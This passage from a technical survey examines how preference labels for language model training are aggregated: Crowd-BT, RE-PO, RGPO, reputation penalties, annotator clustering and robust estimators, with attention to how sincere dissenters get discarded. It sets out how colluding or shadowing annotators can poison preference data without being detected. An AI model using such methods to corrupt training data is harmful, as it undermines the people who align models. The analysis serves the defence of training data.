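Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability η_k for each annotator k to the Bradley–Terry model. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so that σ(r_A − r_B) is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred. Then

P(k reports A over B) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A).

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the true preference is for A with probability 0.73. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 then reports A with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.68. At a reliability of 0.5, this probability is 0.5 whatever the scores are, so a random spammer's labels have no effect on the fit. At a reliability of 0, a vote for A counts fully as a vote for B.

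Under the formula, when two responses have equal scores, every annotator has a probability of 0.5 of choosing either one, so the label gives no information about reliability. When the scores are far apart, the probability that annotator k agrees with them is close to η_k, and a contrary label looks like an error. Disagreeing with the majority therefore lowers an annotator's estimated reliability only slightly when annotators are evenly divided, and much more when the majority is large.

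Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternately estimating the scores and the reliabilities, usually starting with every reliability at 1. They tested it on 100 simulated objects with known scores. A hundred simulated annotators supplied ten labels for each of 400 pairs, and their reliabilities came from distributions with different averages. The table gives the share of object pairs that each method ordered correctly.

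| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all start at 1 | Crowd-BT, start from 5 gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When most annotators are malicious, Crowd-BT converges to the opposite of the truth, as Dawid–Skene does. Setting each annotator's initial reliability from only five gold questions prevents this.

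In the real-data test, 624 crowd workers compared the reading difficulty of passages from 491 documents of known grade level. They made 12,728 comparisons, with a limit of 40 each. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting gave only 66.9%, probably because it discards the margin of each vote. The gain over plain Bradley–Terry is small, but these workers were mostly competent. The task also had a correct order, so the test provides little evidence about sincere differences in values.

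### RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mixture to language model training. Its method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, works with several training objectives, including direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO scores a response by how much more probable the model in training makes it than the original model did. The language model thus replaces Crowd-BT's list of scores and can score responses to new prompts.

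Training takes the labels in small batches. For each label, let p be the current model's probability that the response the annotator chose is truly the better one. The first step is to compute the probability that the label is correct:

w = pη_k / (pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).

If the annotator's reliability is 0.9 but the model gives their choice a probability of 0.2, then w = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69.

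The second step uses w as a training weight. Ordinary DPO minimizes −ln p, which treats the label as certainly correct. RE-PO minimizes

−[w ln p + (1 − w) ln(1 − p)],

so this label counts as 69% of a vote for the chosen response and 31% of a vote for the other.

The third step sets the annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues move it a tenth of the way towards the average in the current batch. The procedure, a form of EM, then repeats on the next batch with the updated model and reliabilities.

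The effect on a dissenter is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how hard each label pushes the score gap towards the annotator's choice. The push is 1 − p in ordinary DPO and w − p in RE-PO. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9:

| Model's probability for the annotator's choice | w | RE-PO push | Ordinary push | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 88% |
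| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 7% |

Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of training. When w is recomputed for every batch, this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below one half. If reliability is above one half, w is always larger than p, so the label still pushes the model towards the annotator's choice, however weakly.

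Reliability can fall below one half quickly. If the model is held fixed and an annotator always picks the response to which it gives a probability of 0.2, two full updates take their reliability from 0.9 to 0.69 and then to 0.36. From that point, their labels count against the responses they pick. If the annotator does this on only a quarter of comparisons, and elsewhere picks responses the model rates at 0.9, their reliability settles at about 0.97 and their contrary labels keep 86% of the ordinary push. But if the model becomes 98% sure of the majority's choice on that quarter, their reliability settles at 0.73 and those labels keep only about 3%. The same figures apply to a targeted adversary with the same pattern of labels.

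Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This is a strong assumption, since the purpose of training is to learn those preferences. They start from models already tuned to follow instructions, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. The starting model therefore strongly influences which annotators the method treats as reliable.

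In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on comparisons built from the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Each comparison had one label and no annotator identity, so they treated all the labels as the work of a single annotator. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against reference answers and the win rate is adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. For Mistral, RE-PO raised DPO's adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%, while two other robust versions of DPO reached 28.1% and 30.1%. For Llama, RE-PO raised it from 40.8% to 44.1%. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly less certain labels, beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and objective.

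The seven-point gain for Mistral comes from discounting labels that are unlikely under the model. It cannot come from telling good annotators from bad, because there was only one reliability to estimate. Some of the discounted labels are plain mistakes. In one case, the prompt asked for a single category number, and RE-PO gave a w of 0.037 to a label favouring a response that went on to invent further questions and answer several wrongly. The size of the gain also depended on tuning. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, the adjusted win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%.

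MultiPref, a human preference dataset with 227 identified annotators and about four labels per comparison, is a better test of annotator weighting. RE-PO raised DPO's adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones. Cao and colleagues call the annotators in the tail noisy, but they had no independent evidence of whether these people were careless, hostile or sincere in their different preferences.

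Cao and colleagues simulated only random corruption. They copied UltraFeedback for one or two artificial annotators, added errors at different rates, and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) describes Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO estimates reliability before training, from the labels alone, so it needs several labels per comparison. The first stage is Dawid–Skene with three categories: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Each annotator has a three-by-three confusion matrix, and their reliability score q is the average of its diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of a correct answer in each category.

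RGPO then takes the most probable category as the label and drops every comparison whose most probable category is a tie. For the rest it computes a consistency weight. Leaving out tie votes, let P be the share of the remaining votes that favour A, with each vote weighted by its annotator's q. The weight comes from the entropy of this split:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

s = 1 − H

scaled weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1).

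The scaled weight multiplies the comparison's term in the DPO loss. With λ = 1, the default, four equally reliable annotators who agree give a weight of 0.88. A three-to-one split gives 0.59 and an even split gives 0.50. If the lone dissenter in the three-to-one split has a q of 0.4 and the others have 0.7, the weight rises to 0.68, so the majority's label counts for more.

These weights differ less than the description of the method suggests, since an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. Dropping ties has a larger effect. In MultiPref, 12.3% of comparisons were ties under an unweighted vote and 29.0% under RGPO. In HelpSteer2, the other dataset, the share rose from 11.7% to 31.9%. Huang and colleagues regard the added ties as ambiguous comparisons that would have confused the model. Their examples of low-consistency comparisons include an even split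 over ways to keep food warm, and a passage of fantasy fiction. They attribute such splits to the ambiguity of open-ended questions and say the hidden preference is a statistical summary, not necessarily an objectively correct answer.

Whether dropping evenly split comparisons loses useful information depends on why people disagreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotation responses express no genuine preference, in which case dropping these comparisons loses little. But the paper also points out that a single reward score discards the fact that people disagreed. For a question about religious consolation, an even split may be the most useful information in the labels.

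Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, with the same 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which have up to six labels each. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two related objectives, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used unweighted votes and also dropped ties. On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama's adjusted AlpacaEval win rate under DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen's Arena-Hard win rate under DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain on MultiPref was in Qwen's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate under SimPO, which rose from 69.1% to 85.4%. On HelpSteer2, Llama's Arena-Hard win rate under SimPO rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it scored before any of this training.

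For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, most of the improvement came from the reliability stage. The adjusted win rate was 37.5% without the consistency weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates, which was barely above plain DPO. Removing labels that annotators had marked as unsure or guessed gave 36.1%. The experiments did not include simulated attackers or a known group of dissenters.

### A sharpness parameter for each annotator

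Another family of models gives each annotator a parameter β that multiplies the score gap. In the form that Liu and colleagues give in their survey,

P(k reports A over B) = σ(β_k(r_A − r_B)).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If A's score is higher by 1, lowering β to 0.1 reduces the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.52, and at β = 0 the choice is random. A higher β makes choosing the higher-scored response more likely.

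A low β models an annotator's disagreements with the majority as noise, even when they reflect different preferences. For example, an annotator might agree with everyone on factual questions but always prefer secular replies where most people prefer religious ones. This annotator is perfectly consistent, but the best-fitting β is low because a single value has to cover both kinds of question. The fitted model then predicts nearly random choices even on factual questions, and the annotator's factual labels have less influence on the scores.

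The β model also penalizes dissent on lopsided comparisons more heavily than Crowd-BT does. With a score gap of 5, an annotator with β = 1 has a probability of 0.007 of choosing the lower-scoring response, compared with about 0.11 for a Crowd-BT annotator with a reliability of 0.9. A few contrary labels on comparisons with a large estimated score gap are therefore strong evidence for a low β.

Some later versions let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. This would protect the annotator's factual labels, but the preference for secular replies would still appear as noise on that topic. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* defines reliability in a way that suits dissenters better. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their own values. The match may be poor, for instance, when the annotator lacks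 the knowledge to check an answer, but a well-informed dissenter counts as reliable. In a setting where annotators were likely to misjudge, the adjusted models put more weight on factual accuracy than existing methods did.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) lets the reliability parameter β go below zero, so a label flipper's choices become useful evidence. A negative β means that an annotator's preferences are reversed on every comparison, which fits a flipper but few real dissenters. Allowing negative values also brings back the mirror-image solution, because reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method starts with equal trust in everyone and no score differences, so the larger camp determines which of the two solutions it reaches. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it chose correctly about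 99% of the time. On four simulated robot-control tasks with adversarial annotators, it outperformed a baseline that trusts everyone equally and two methods that filter or correct individual labels.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used β to simulate crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who all judged the same pairs of robot movements, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%. It weighted each person's vote using patterns of agreement across the crowd, which usually beat majority vote, especially when error rates varied widely. The statistical method it borrowed can detect a "cartel", which originally meant a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. *Crowd-PrefRL* uses the word for a minority that consistently differs from the majority, for example because it has other goals, so the same calculation can identify dissenters as well as colluders.

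Of these studies, only that exploratory work simulated a sincere minority, and it involved walking robots. None of the language model experiments included a sincere minority or adversaries who coordinated on a target.

### Sparse labels and missing identities

With a scoring model, annotators don't need to judge the same comparisons, but each must still provide enough labels. Suppose an annotator's true reliability is 0.8. If the correct answers were known, 19 labels, the median in PRISM, would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.09. In Crowd-BT and RE-PO, the correct answers are uncertain. If every comparison has a score gap of 1, the standard error with 19 labels rises to 0.24 even when the scores are known exactly, so a good annotator could easily look like a spammer. With 184 labels, the average in MultiPref, the standard error is still about 0.08.

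Huang and colleagues found this problem in MultiPref. RGPO's reliability scores averaged 0.65, with a long tail below 0.4. The tail consisted mainly of people who had labelled very few comparisons, so removing the lowest-scoring annotators would mostly have removed newcomers.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, had a similar difficulty with a network that has a separate output for each annotator. In a dataset about emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels. The network beat one trained on majority labels for two of six emotions when it included all the annotators, and for four when it included only the other 53. The exclusion was based only on the number of labels, but it would also have removed any view held mainly by occasional annotators.

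Many public datasets lack the information these methods need. Chhan and colleagues note that preference datasets typically do not combine annotator identities with several labels per comparison, partly because of cost. Cao and colleagues justify using a single virtual annotator on the grounds that one annotator with the average reliability of two can represent both. This gives the right overall error rate but assigns the same weight to a careful annotator and a careless one. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for identity. The six positions showed different scoring habits, but each may mix labels from many people, so averaging could hide a dissenter's pattern.

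### Majority-labelled tests and single judges

The reported gains for RE-PO and RGPO come from benchmarks on which a language model judges the responses. Suppose 70% of users want a religious reply to a question about grief, 30% want a secular one, and the judge always favors the religious reply. A model that always gives the religious reply would then score higher than one that gives the secular reply 30% of the time, so erasing the minority's labels would raise the score. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and found similar gains. The improvement is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one judge, but the repeated test does not measure how well the trained model serves users who disagree with both judges.

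A test set labelled by majority vote also hides the minority's preferences. Keeping every individual label does not solve this if models are scored on how many labels they match, because that favours a model that always predicts the majority's choice. In the example, such a model matches 70% of individual labels, while one that predicts each choice as often as people make it matches 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Scoring the predicted probabilities, for example with Kullback–Leibler divergence, avoids this because a prediction of 0.7 then scores best.

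Davani and colleagues used a network with a separate output for each annotator to predict labels on 27,665 social-media posts, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech, with about three labels per post. A majority vote over these outputs predicted the majority label better than a network trained directly on majority labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 59.5 against 57.3. A developer could try to raise that score further by giving more weight to some annotators' outputs, but Davani and colleagues caution that this may marginalize under-represented views more than majority voting does, since outputs that often disagree with the majority risk being excluded. Under a plain majority vote, dissenters still have a full vote even when they lose. Davani and colleagues also compared each output with the labels of the annotator it represents, and ignoring a dissenter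 lowers the score on that test.

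## Reputation scores for annotators who follow no fixed error model

The models so far assume that each annotator has a stable pattern of errors, but a real annotator may answer the first 20 comparisons carefully and click at random afterwards, or always choose A on some topics and B on others. Jagabathula and colleagues try to detect such annotators without modelling their behaviour. Their algorithms assign each annotator a penalty for conflicts with other annotators. A low penalty means a good reputation, and the algorithms treat the annotators with the highest penalties as adversaries.

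Even the simplest strategy, giving every item the same label, is harder to catch than it looks, because a filter for it can also remove careful annotators. In three of the real datasets that Jagabathula and colleagues examined, about 30%, 17% and 9% of workers gave every item the same label. Suppose 95 careful annotators happen to receive only comparisons where A is right, while five others receive a mixture. A filter that removes everyone with uniform labels would remove the 95, even though they made no mistakes.

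Annotators who coordinate also depart from the coin model. Adversaries who err independently of one another still fit it as low-skill annotators, so some ordinary methods can handle them. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, simulated 80 workers, up to half of them adversaries, and found that the adversaries did more damage the more their answers depended on each other.

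### The soft penalty

The soft penalty uses only contested comparisons, meaning those with at least one vote on each side. For each of these, an annotator's penalty is one divided by the number of people who gave the same label. If seven people vote for A and three for B, each A voter receives a penalty of 1/7 and each B voter receives 1/3. A lone dissenter receives 1. The annotator's score is the average of these penalties, so labelling many comparisons does not by itself raise it.

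In the earlier table of five annotators and ten comparisons, Ruth disagreed with the majority on the first nine. On six of those, one other person voted with her, so her penalty is 1/2 each time. On the other three she was alone, and her penalty is 1 each time. On the tenth she was one of three A voters, so her penalty is 1/3. Her average penalty is 0.63, while the other four annotators each average 0.34. Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, the soft penalty never reverses Ruth's vote, but it does make her the first candidate for removal.

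The method needs several labels per comparison. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so no comparison is contested and no one is penalized. With two labels per comparison, any disagreement gives both annotators the full penalty of 1, so the penalty cannot be used to tell which of them is unusual.

### The hard penalty

The soft penalty falls as more annotators give the same label, so colluders can lower their penalties by agreeing with each other. Suppose 200 honest annotators label 25 comparisons each, so that each of 1,000 comparisons gets five correct labels. Six colluders then label all 1,000 wrongly. On every comparison, each honest annotator receives a penalty of 1/5 and each colluder 1/6. An operator who removes the six annotators with the highest penalties therefore removes six honest people. Majority vote gets every comparison wrong, and so does EM when it starts from the majority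 vote.

The hard penalty instead charges one representative of each side the full amount, and adds up the charges without averaging them. The algorithm picks the representatives so as to minimize

Σ_j d_j(d_j + 1)/2,

where d_j is the number of charges that annotator j receives. Charges of 3 and 1 for two annotators cost 6 + 1 = 7, while charges of 2 and 2 cost 3 + 3 = 6, so the rule spreads charges as evenly as the labels allow. Computer scientists call the result an optimal semi-matching and use it to divide jobs among machines. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2014), in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, had already used semi-matchings to filter workers.

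In the example, each of the 1,000 comparisons produces one charge for the correct side and one for the wrong side. The 200 honest annotators share the charges for the correct side, at five each, and the six colluders share those for the wrong side, at about 167 each. Agreeing with one another no longer helps the colluders, who would need twice as many accounts to halve the charges on each account.

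The algorithm can also use the charges to decide the labels. For each comparison, it outputs the answer whose representative has fewer charges. Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on the damage colluders can then do, whatever their strategy. If the honest annotators never err, six colluders in this example can corrupt the labels of at most 60 of the 1,000 comparisons.

That limit rises with the number of honest annotators who make mistakes. If all of them sometimes do, the limit covers every comparison and guarantees nothing. This matters for preference data, where most people sometimes disagree with the majority. Suppose every annotator labels 25 comparisons, and 48 colluders put all their labels on 200 targets, with six false labels on each. If the honest annotators always agree with each other, each colluder gets about 4.2 charges and each honest annotator gets an average of 1. But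 if the honest annotators also split on the other 800 comparisons, both sides of each split add charges, which all fall on honest annotators because the colluders label only the targets. The honest average rises to 9, so the colluders look more reliable than the honest annotators.

The hard penalty is also unfair to prolific annotators, because it adds up charges without dividing by the number of labels. Someone who has labelled 2,000 comparisons can collect more charges than a careless newcomer just because more of the comparisons they labelled were disputed.

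### How large the honest majority must be

Jagabathula and colleagues prove their guarantees separately for different kinds of crowd. The simplest crowd has no adversaries, and each annotator has a fixed accuracy p. If the average accuracy is μ and each comparison has r labels, the expected soft penalty is

g(μ) − p[g(μ) − g(1 − μ)], where g(x) = (1 − xʳ) / (r(1 − x)).

As long as μ is above one half, more accurate people have lower expected penalties. With μ = 0.8 and five labels per comparison, someone with an accuracy of 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.29, and someone with 0.6 expects 0.42. (The proofs count unanimous comparisons too, which makes little difference in practice.)

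An annotator's actual penalty can differ from its expected value by more than that gap. For an annotator with 25 labels, the proof guarantees only that the chance of the penalty exceeding its expected value by 0.1 is below 46%. With 200 labels, the bound falls to 0.2%. As the crowd grows, classifying all sufficiently accurate annotators correctly requires more labels per annotator, but this number only has to grow as fast as the logarithm of the number of annotators.

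When some annotators are adversaries who always answer A, honest annotators have the lower expected penalty only if two conditions hold. First, the honest share of the crowd times the average honest accuracy must exceed one half, so with an accuracy of 0.8, more than 62.5% of annotators must be honest. Second, the honest share must exceed a minimum that rises as A becomes more common among the true answers. At the same accuracy and with five labels per comparison, that minimum is about 75% when A and B are equally common, and about 88% when A is right 70% of the time. When A is right 80% of the time, no honest majority is large enough, because an annotator who always answers A is then as accurate as the average honest one. Shuffling the order of the responses keeps preference data near the balanced case.

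When the conditions hold, the share of adversaries that the soft penalty misses goes to zero as the numbers of annotators and labels per annotator grow. The share of honest annotators it wrongly flags does not always go to zero, because those with low accuracy remain hard to distinguish from adversaries.

### Adversaries who shadow honest annotators

The strongest adversaries in the paper have unlimited computing power, coordinate and know every honest label. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that k such adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest annotators, even when honest annotators are in the majority and never make mistakes.

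The attackers look for a target set of comparisons that at most k honest people have labelled. Each attacker then copies the labels of one of those people, except on the target comparisons, where the attacker gives the opposite label. In this example, k is 2 and the targets are comparisons 1 and 2.

| Account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | If A is right on 1 and 2 | If B is right on 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
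| P | A | A | A | – | Honest | Adversary |
| Q | A | A | – | A | Honest | Adversary |
| R | B | B | A | – | Adversary | Honest |
| S | B | B | – | A | Adversary | Honest |
| T, U, V | – | – | A | A | Honest | Honest |

If A is right, R shadows P and S shadows Q. If B is right, the honest annotators would have given the labels now in rows R and S, and their shadows would have produced rows P and Q. Both cases lead to the same set of rows in a different order. An algorithm that uses only the accounts' labels must therefore give the same answers in both cases, and in one of the cases those answers are wrong for at least half of the target comparisons. Guessing which pair is adversarial has a 50% chance of misclassifying all four people. The honest majority does not help, because T, U and V never labelled the disputed comparisons.

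The damage the theorem guarantees can be small. If every comparison has r honest labels, k adversaries can always corrupt about k/(2r) comparisons, so 50 adversaries facing five honest labels per comparison can corrupt at least five. That may be enough for an attacker who cares about only one topic.

The proof assumes that attackers can see honest annotators' labels, as they can on public review sites such as Yelp. Annotation platforms usually hide these labels, but an attacker can guess them on easy comparisons, and imperfect guesses may be enough for the attack to work.

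The seven rows could also come from honest annotators who disagree. Comparisons 1 and 2 might be about religious consolation, with P and Q preferring one kind of reply and R and S the other. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that honest annotators always agree.

### Tests on crowdsourced labels

Jagabathula and colleagues tested both penalties on five crowdsourced datasets, after dropping workers with fewer than three labels. They removed the worker with the highest penalty, recalculated everyone else's, and repeated this up to ten times. Then they passed the remaining labels to six aggregation algorithms, including majority vote, EM and the spectral version of EM. The table gives the percentage of items labelled correctly before and after filtering with the hard penalty.

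| Dataset | Workers | Items | Majority vote: before | After | EM: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 164 | 800 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Order of events | 76 | 462 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Document relevance 1 | 68 | 711 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Document relevance 2 | 386 | 2,269 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66 | 1,000 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 71.7 |

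The main result is an average relative improvement of 9.8% across the six algorithms, or about 6.6 percentage points. A few very large improvements account for much of this average, and the median gain over all 30 combinations of dataset and algorithm was about two percentage points. KOS, an algorithm designed for crowds in which everyone labels the same number of items, rose from 49.7% to 91.6% on textual entailment and from 56.9% to 93.7% on the order of events. Spectral EM rose from 56.1% to 94.4% on the order of events. Both algorithms had been close to guessing on these datasets, while plain majority vote was already above 90%.

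The figures also use the number of removals, from one to ten, that gave the best accuracy, which an operator could not identify without the true labels. Across all numbers of removals, filtering with the hard penalty matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases on average and reduced it in the other 30%. At its best, the soft penalty raised the accuracy of majority vote by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the hard penalty.

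The true labels for textual entailment and the order of events came from experts. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected the crowd labels for both and compared them with existing expert annotations. Experts agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of items in different parts of the entailment data, so a crowd at 92% had little room to improve. Jagabathula and colleagues do not say who set the true labels for the other three datasets, which show the largest gains for majority vote. Judging a tweet's sentiment or a document's relevance is also more subjective than judging which event came first.

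In a separate simulation, 100 workers included about 30 adversaries who either answered at random or always gave the same label. Of the ten workers each method removed, between 70% and 94% were adversaries or honest workers with an accuracy below 0.85. The hard penalty did better when the adversaries labeled many items, and the soft penalty did slightly better when they did not. This measure counts removing a weak honest worker as a success, so it doesn't show how many honest workers were removed.

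### Clustering annotators by agreement

Both penalties score annotators one at a time. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) instead divide the whole crowd into two groups based on how often each pair of annotators agrees.

The method relies on a regularity in the agreement rates of honest annotators. If each has a single accuracy, the agreement formula given earlier applies, and an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 agrees with colleagues of accuracy 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at rates of 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.7 agrees with the same colleagues at rates of 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62. Both lists rise in equal steps, and a few numbers are enough to describe every honest annotator's list. Colluders can agree with one another at any rate, so their lists need not follow this pattern. If honest annotators have full confusion matrices instead,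 the pattern is more complicated but still constrained, and when there are two possible answers the method needs more than four honest annotators to establish it.

The algorithm first cleans the table of agreement rates by filling in values for pairs of annotators with no items in common and setting aside isolated outliers. It then tries to rebuild each annotator's list of agreement rates as a weighted sum of other annotators' lists, and groups annotators whose lists help rebuild one another into two clusters. It does not identify which cluster is honest, so Traganitis and Giannakis either assume the larger one is or pick the one that contains an annotator they already trust.

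The method keeps the other cluster because adversaries who lie on only some items still provide information on the rest. It uses Dawid–Skene to combine that cluster's labels into a single set, as if they came from one person. A final run of Dawid–Skene adds this artificial annotator to the honest group, with its own estimated reliability, so forty colluders together count as one annotator.

The tests used two types of simulated adversary. Both gave a shared wrong answer on a randomly chosen part of the data. On the remaining items, one type always answered correctly, while the other imitated an ordinary annotator by making independent mistakes. In a synthetic crowd of 60, with half the items under attack, plain Dawid–Skene stayed accurate against the imitators until they made up about 20% of the crowd, then became the least accurate method. The clustering method stayed accurate well beyond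 that point. With one trusted annotator, it was also more accurate than the other methods at most levels of contamination by the otherwise-correct type, including some above one half.

Traganitis and Giannakis then turned some of the annotators in six real datasets into adversaries, and the clustering method beat the alternatives at most contamination levels. On some datasets its accuracy dipped when only 10% were adversaries, perhaps because the clustering step works poorly when groups differ greatly in size. When the imitators corrupted only a small share of items, the algorithm put all the annotators in one cluster and detected no adversaries. A targeted attack on preference data would probably also corrupt only a small share of items. The method's accuracy has not been proven, and it assumes that adversaries cannot see honest labels, so it does not account for the shadowing attack.

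### A dissenting group as an outlier

Jagabathula and colleagues treat the majority opinion as the truth on subjective tasks, so their method counts anyone who sincerely prefers secular replies as wrong whenever most people prefer religious ones. Their formulas rank such a person below someone who never reads the question. In a crowd with 90% honest annotators of average accuracy 0.8, five labels per comparison, and A and B equally common, the expected soft penalty is 0.26 for someone who is always right, 0.41 for someone who always clicks A, and 0.64 for an honest person who is always "wrong". Anyone who agrees with the majority less than about 60% of the time has a higher expected penalty than the person who always clicks A. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that the honest people their method flags do have low reliability. This is a good defence for factual questions, but for questions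 of value, low reliability only means being in the minority.

Repeated removal makes this worse. Suppose ten people label the same value questions and always split seven to three. Each of the three receives a penalty of 1/3 per comparison, while each of the seven receives 1/7. If the operator removes one of the three, the penalty for the other two rises to 1/2, and after the next removal the last one's penalty is 1. Each remaining dissenter looks more extreme, although nobody has changed an answer. Once all three are gone, no contested comparisons remain and every penalty is zero. The hard penalty produces the same sequence.

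Some of the workers removed in the real-data test may have been dissenters. Four in the tweet dataset and two in a relevance dataset were accurate on items with one true label but not the other. Jagabathula and colleagues suggest that these workers had biased views of a subjective question. Removing them would raise measured accuracy whether they were careless or read the tweets differently.

The hard penalty can be less harsh on a lone dissenter. In the five-person table, it can divide the 20 charges equally, at four each, because someone else can take the charge on most of the comparisons where another annotator gave the same label as Ruth. Ruth's score is then no worse than anyone else's, but a label flipper with the same row would also go undetected.

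In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) score annotators by how well a model can predict their labels from everyone else's. Someone who always disagrees is as predictable as someone who always agrees, so annotators who answer at random score worst. They tested this on mammograms and medical records by adding simulated annotators who flipped the true label at a set rate. Such a score would not flag a consistent dissenter, but it would also miss an annotator who consistently flips labels. In their experiments, the model's accuracy fell considerably only when a large proportion of annotators flipped labels consistently.

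The clustering method does not protect dissenters who share a view. The imitators in Traganitis and Giannakis's simulation gave the same minority answer on some items and behaved like ordinary annotators on the rest. Thirty annotators in a pool of a hundred would do the same if they shared a religious outlook and otherwise judged responses like everyone else. If the algorithm separates them from the other seventy, their thirty votes become one vote among 71. They keep some influence on factual questions, but almost none on the questions where they differ. If the operator's one trusted annotator is among the thirty, the algorithm will treat the seventy as the adversaries instead.

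## Trimmed means, medians and caps on one annotator's influence

Methods based on reputation scores or clusters identify annotators to distrust and then discount their labels. Other statistical methods skip this step and combine everyone's values in a way that limits how much any small group can change the result. The simplest estimate a single number, such as the score of one response or the share of people who prefer it. They don't classify dissenters as adversaries, but some still discard dissenters' votes.

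### Contamination and breakdown points

These methods usually start from a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Most values come from an honest distribution G, but with probability ε a value comes from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses freely. The observed values then follow

P = (1 − ε)G + εQ,

where ε is the contamination fraction. If the honest values average μ and the adversary's values average ν, the overall mean shifts by ε(ν − μ). On a scale with no limits, the adversary can make ν as large as they like, so even a tiny ε can move the mean anywhere.

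The table compares the mean with two alternatives. Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n values, and m is the number of values the operator drops from each end.

| Estimator | Formula | Breakdown point | Bad values needed out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ xᵢ | 1/n | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Σ x₍ᵢ₎ / (n − 2m), for i from m + 1 to n − m | (m + 1)/n | 3, if m = 2 |
| Median | the middle value, or the average of the two middle values | about 1/2 | 5 |

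Breakdown points are less informative for yes/no votes, which can't be arbitrarily large. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, an adversary with 10% of the votes can move an honest average of 0.70 only to between 0.63 and 0.73. The median has the highest breakdown point, but it is the easiest estimator to overturn when the vote is close. Suppose honest people split 55 to 45 in favour of A, so the median is 1. If adversaries then supply 10% of all votes and always choose B, A's share falls to 49.5% and the median drops to 0.

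### Ten votes

Suppose ten people compare two responses, and seven vote for A and three for B. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the mean is 0.70. Dropping the two lowest and two highest votes leaves one 0 and five 1s, which average 0.83. Dropping three from each end leaves only 1s, so the trimmed mean is 1.0, the same as the median.

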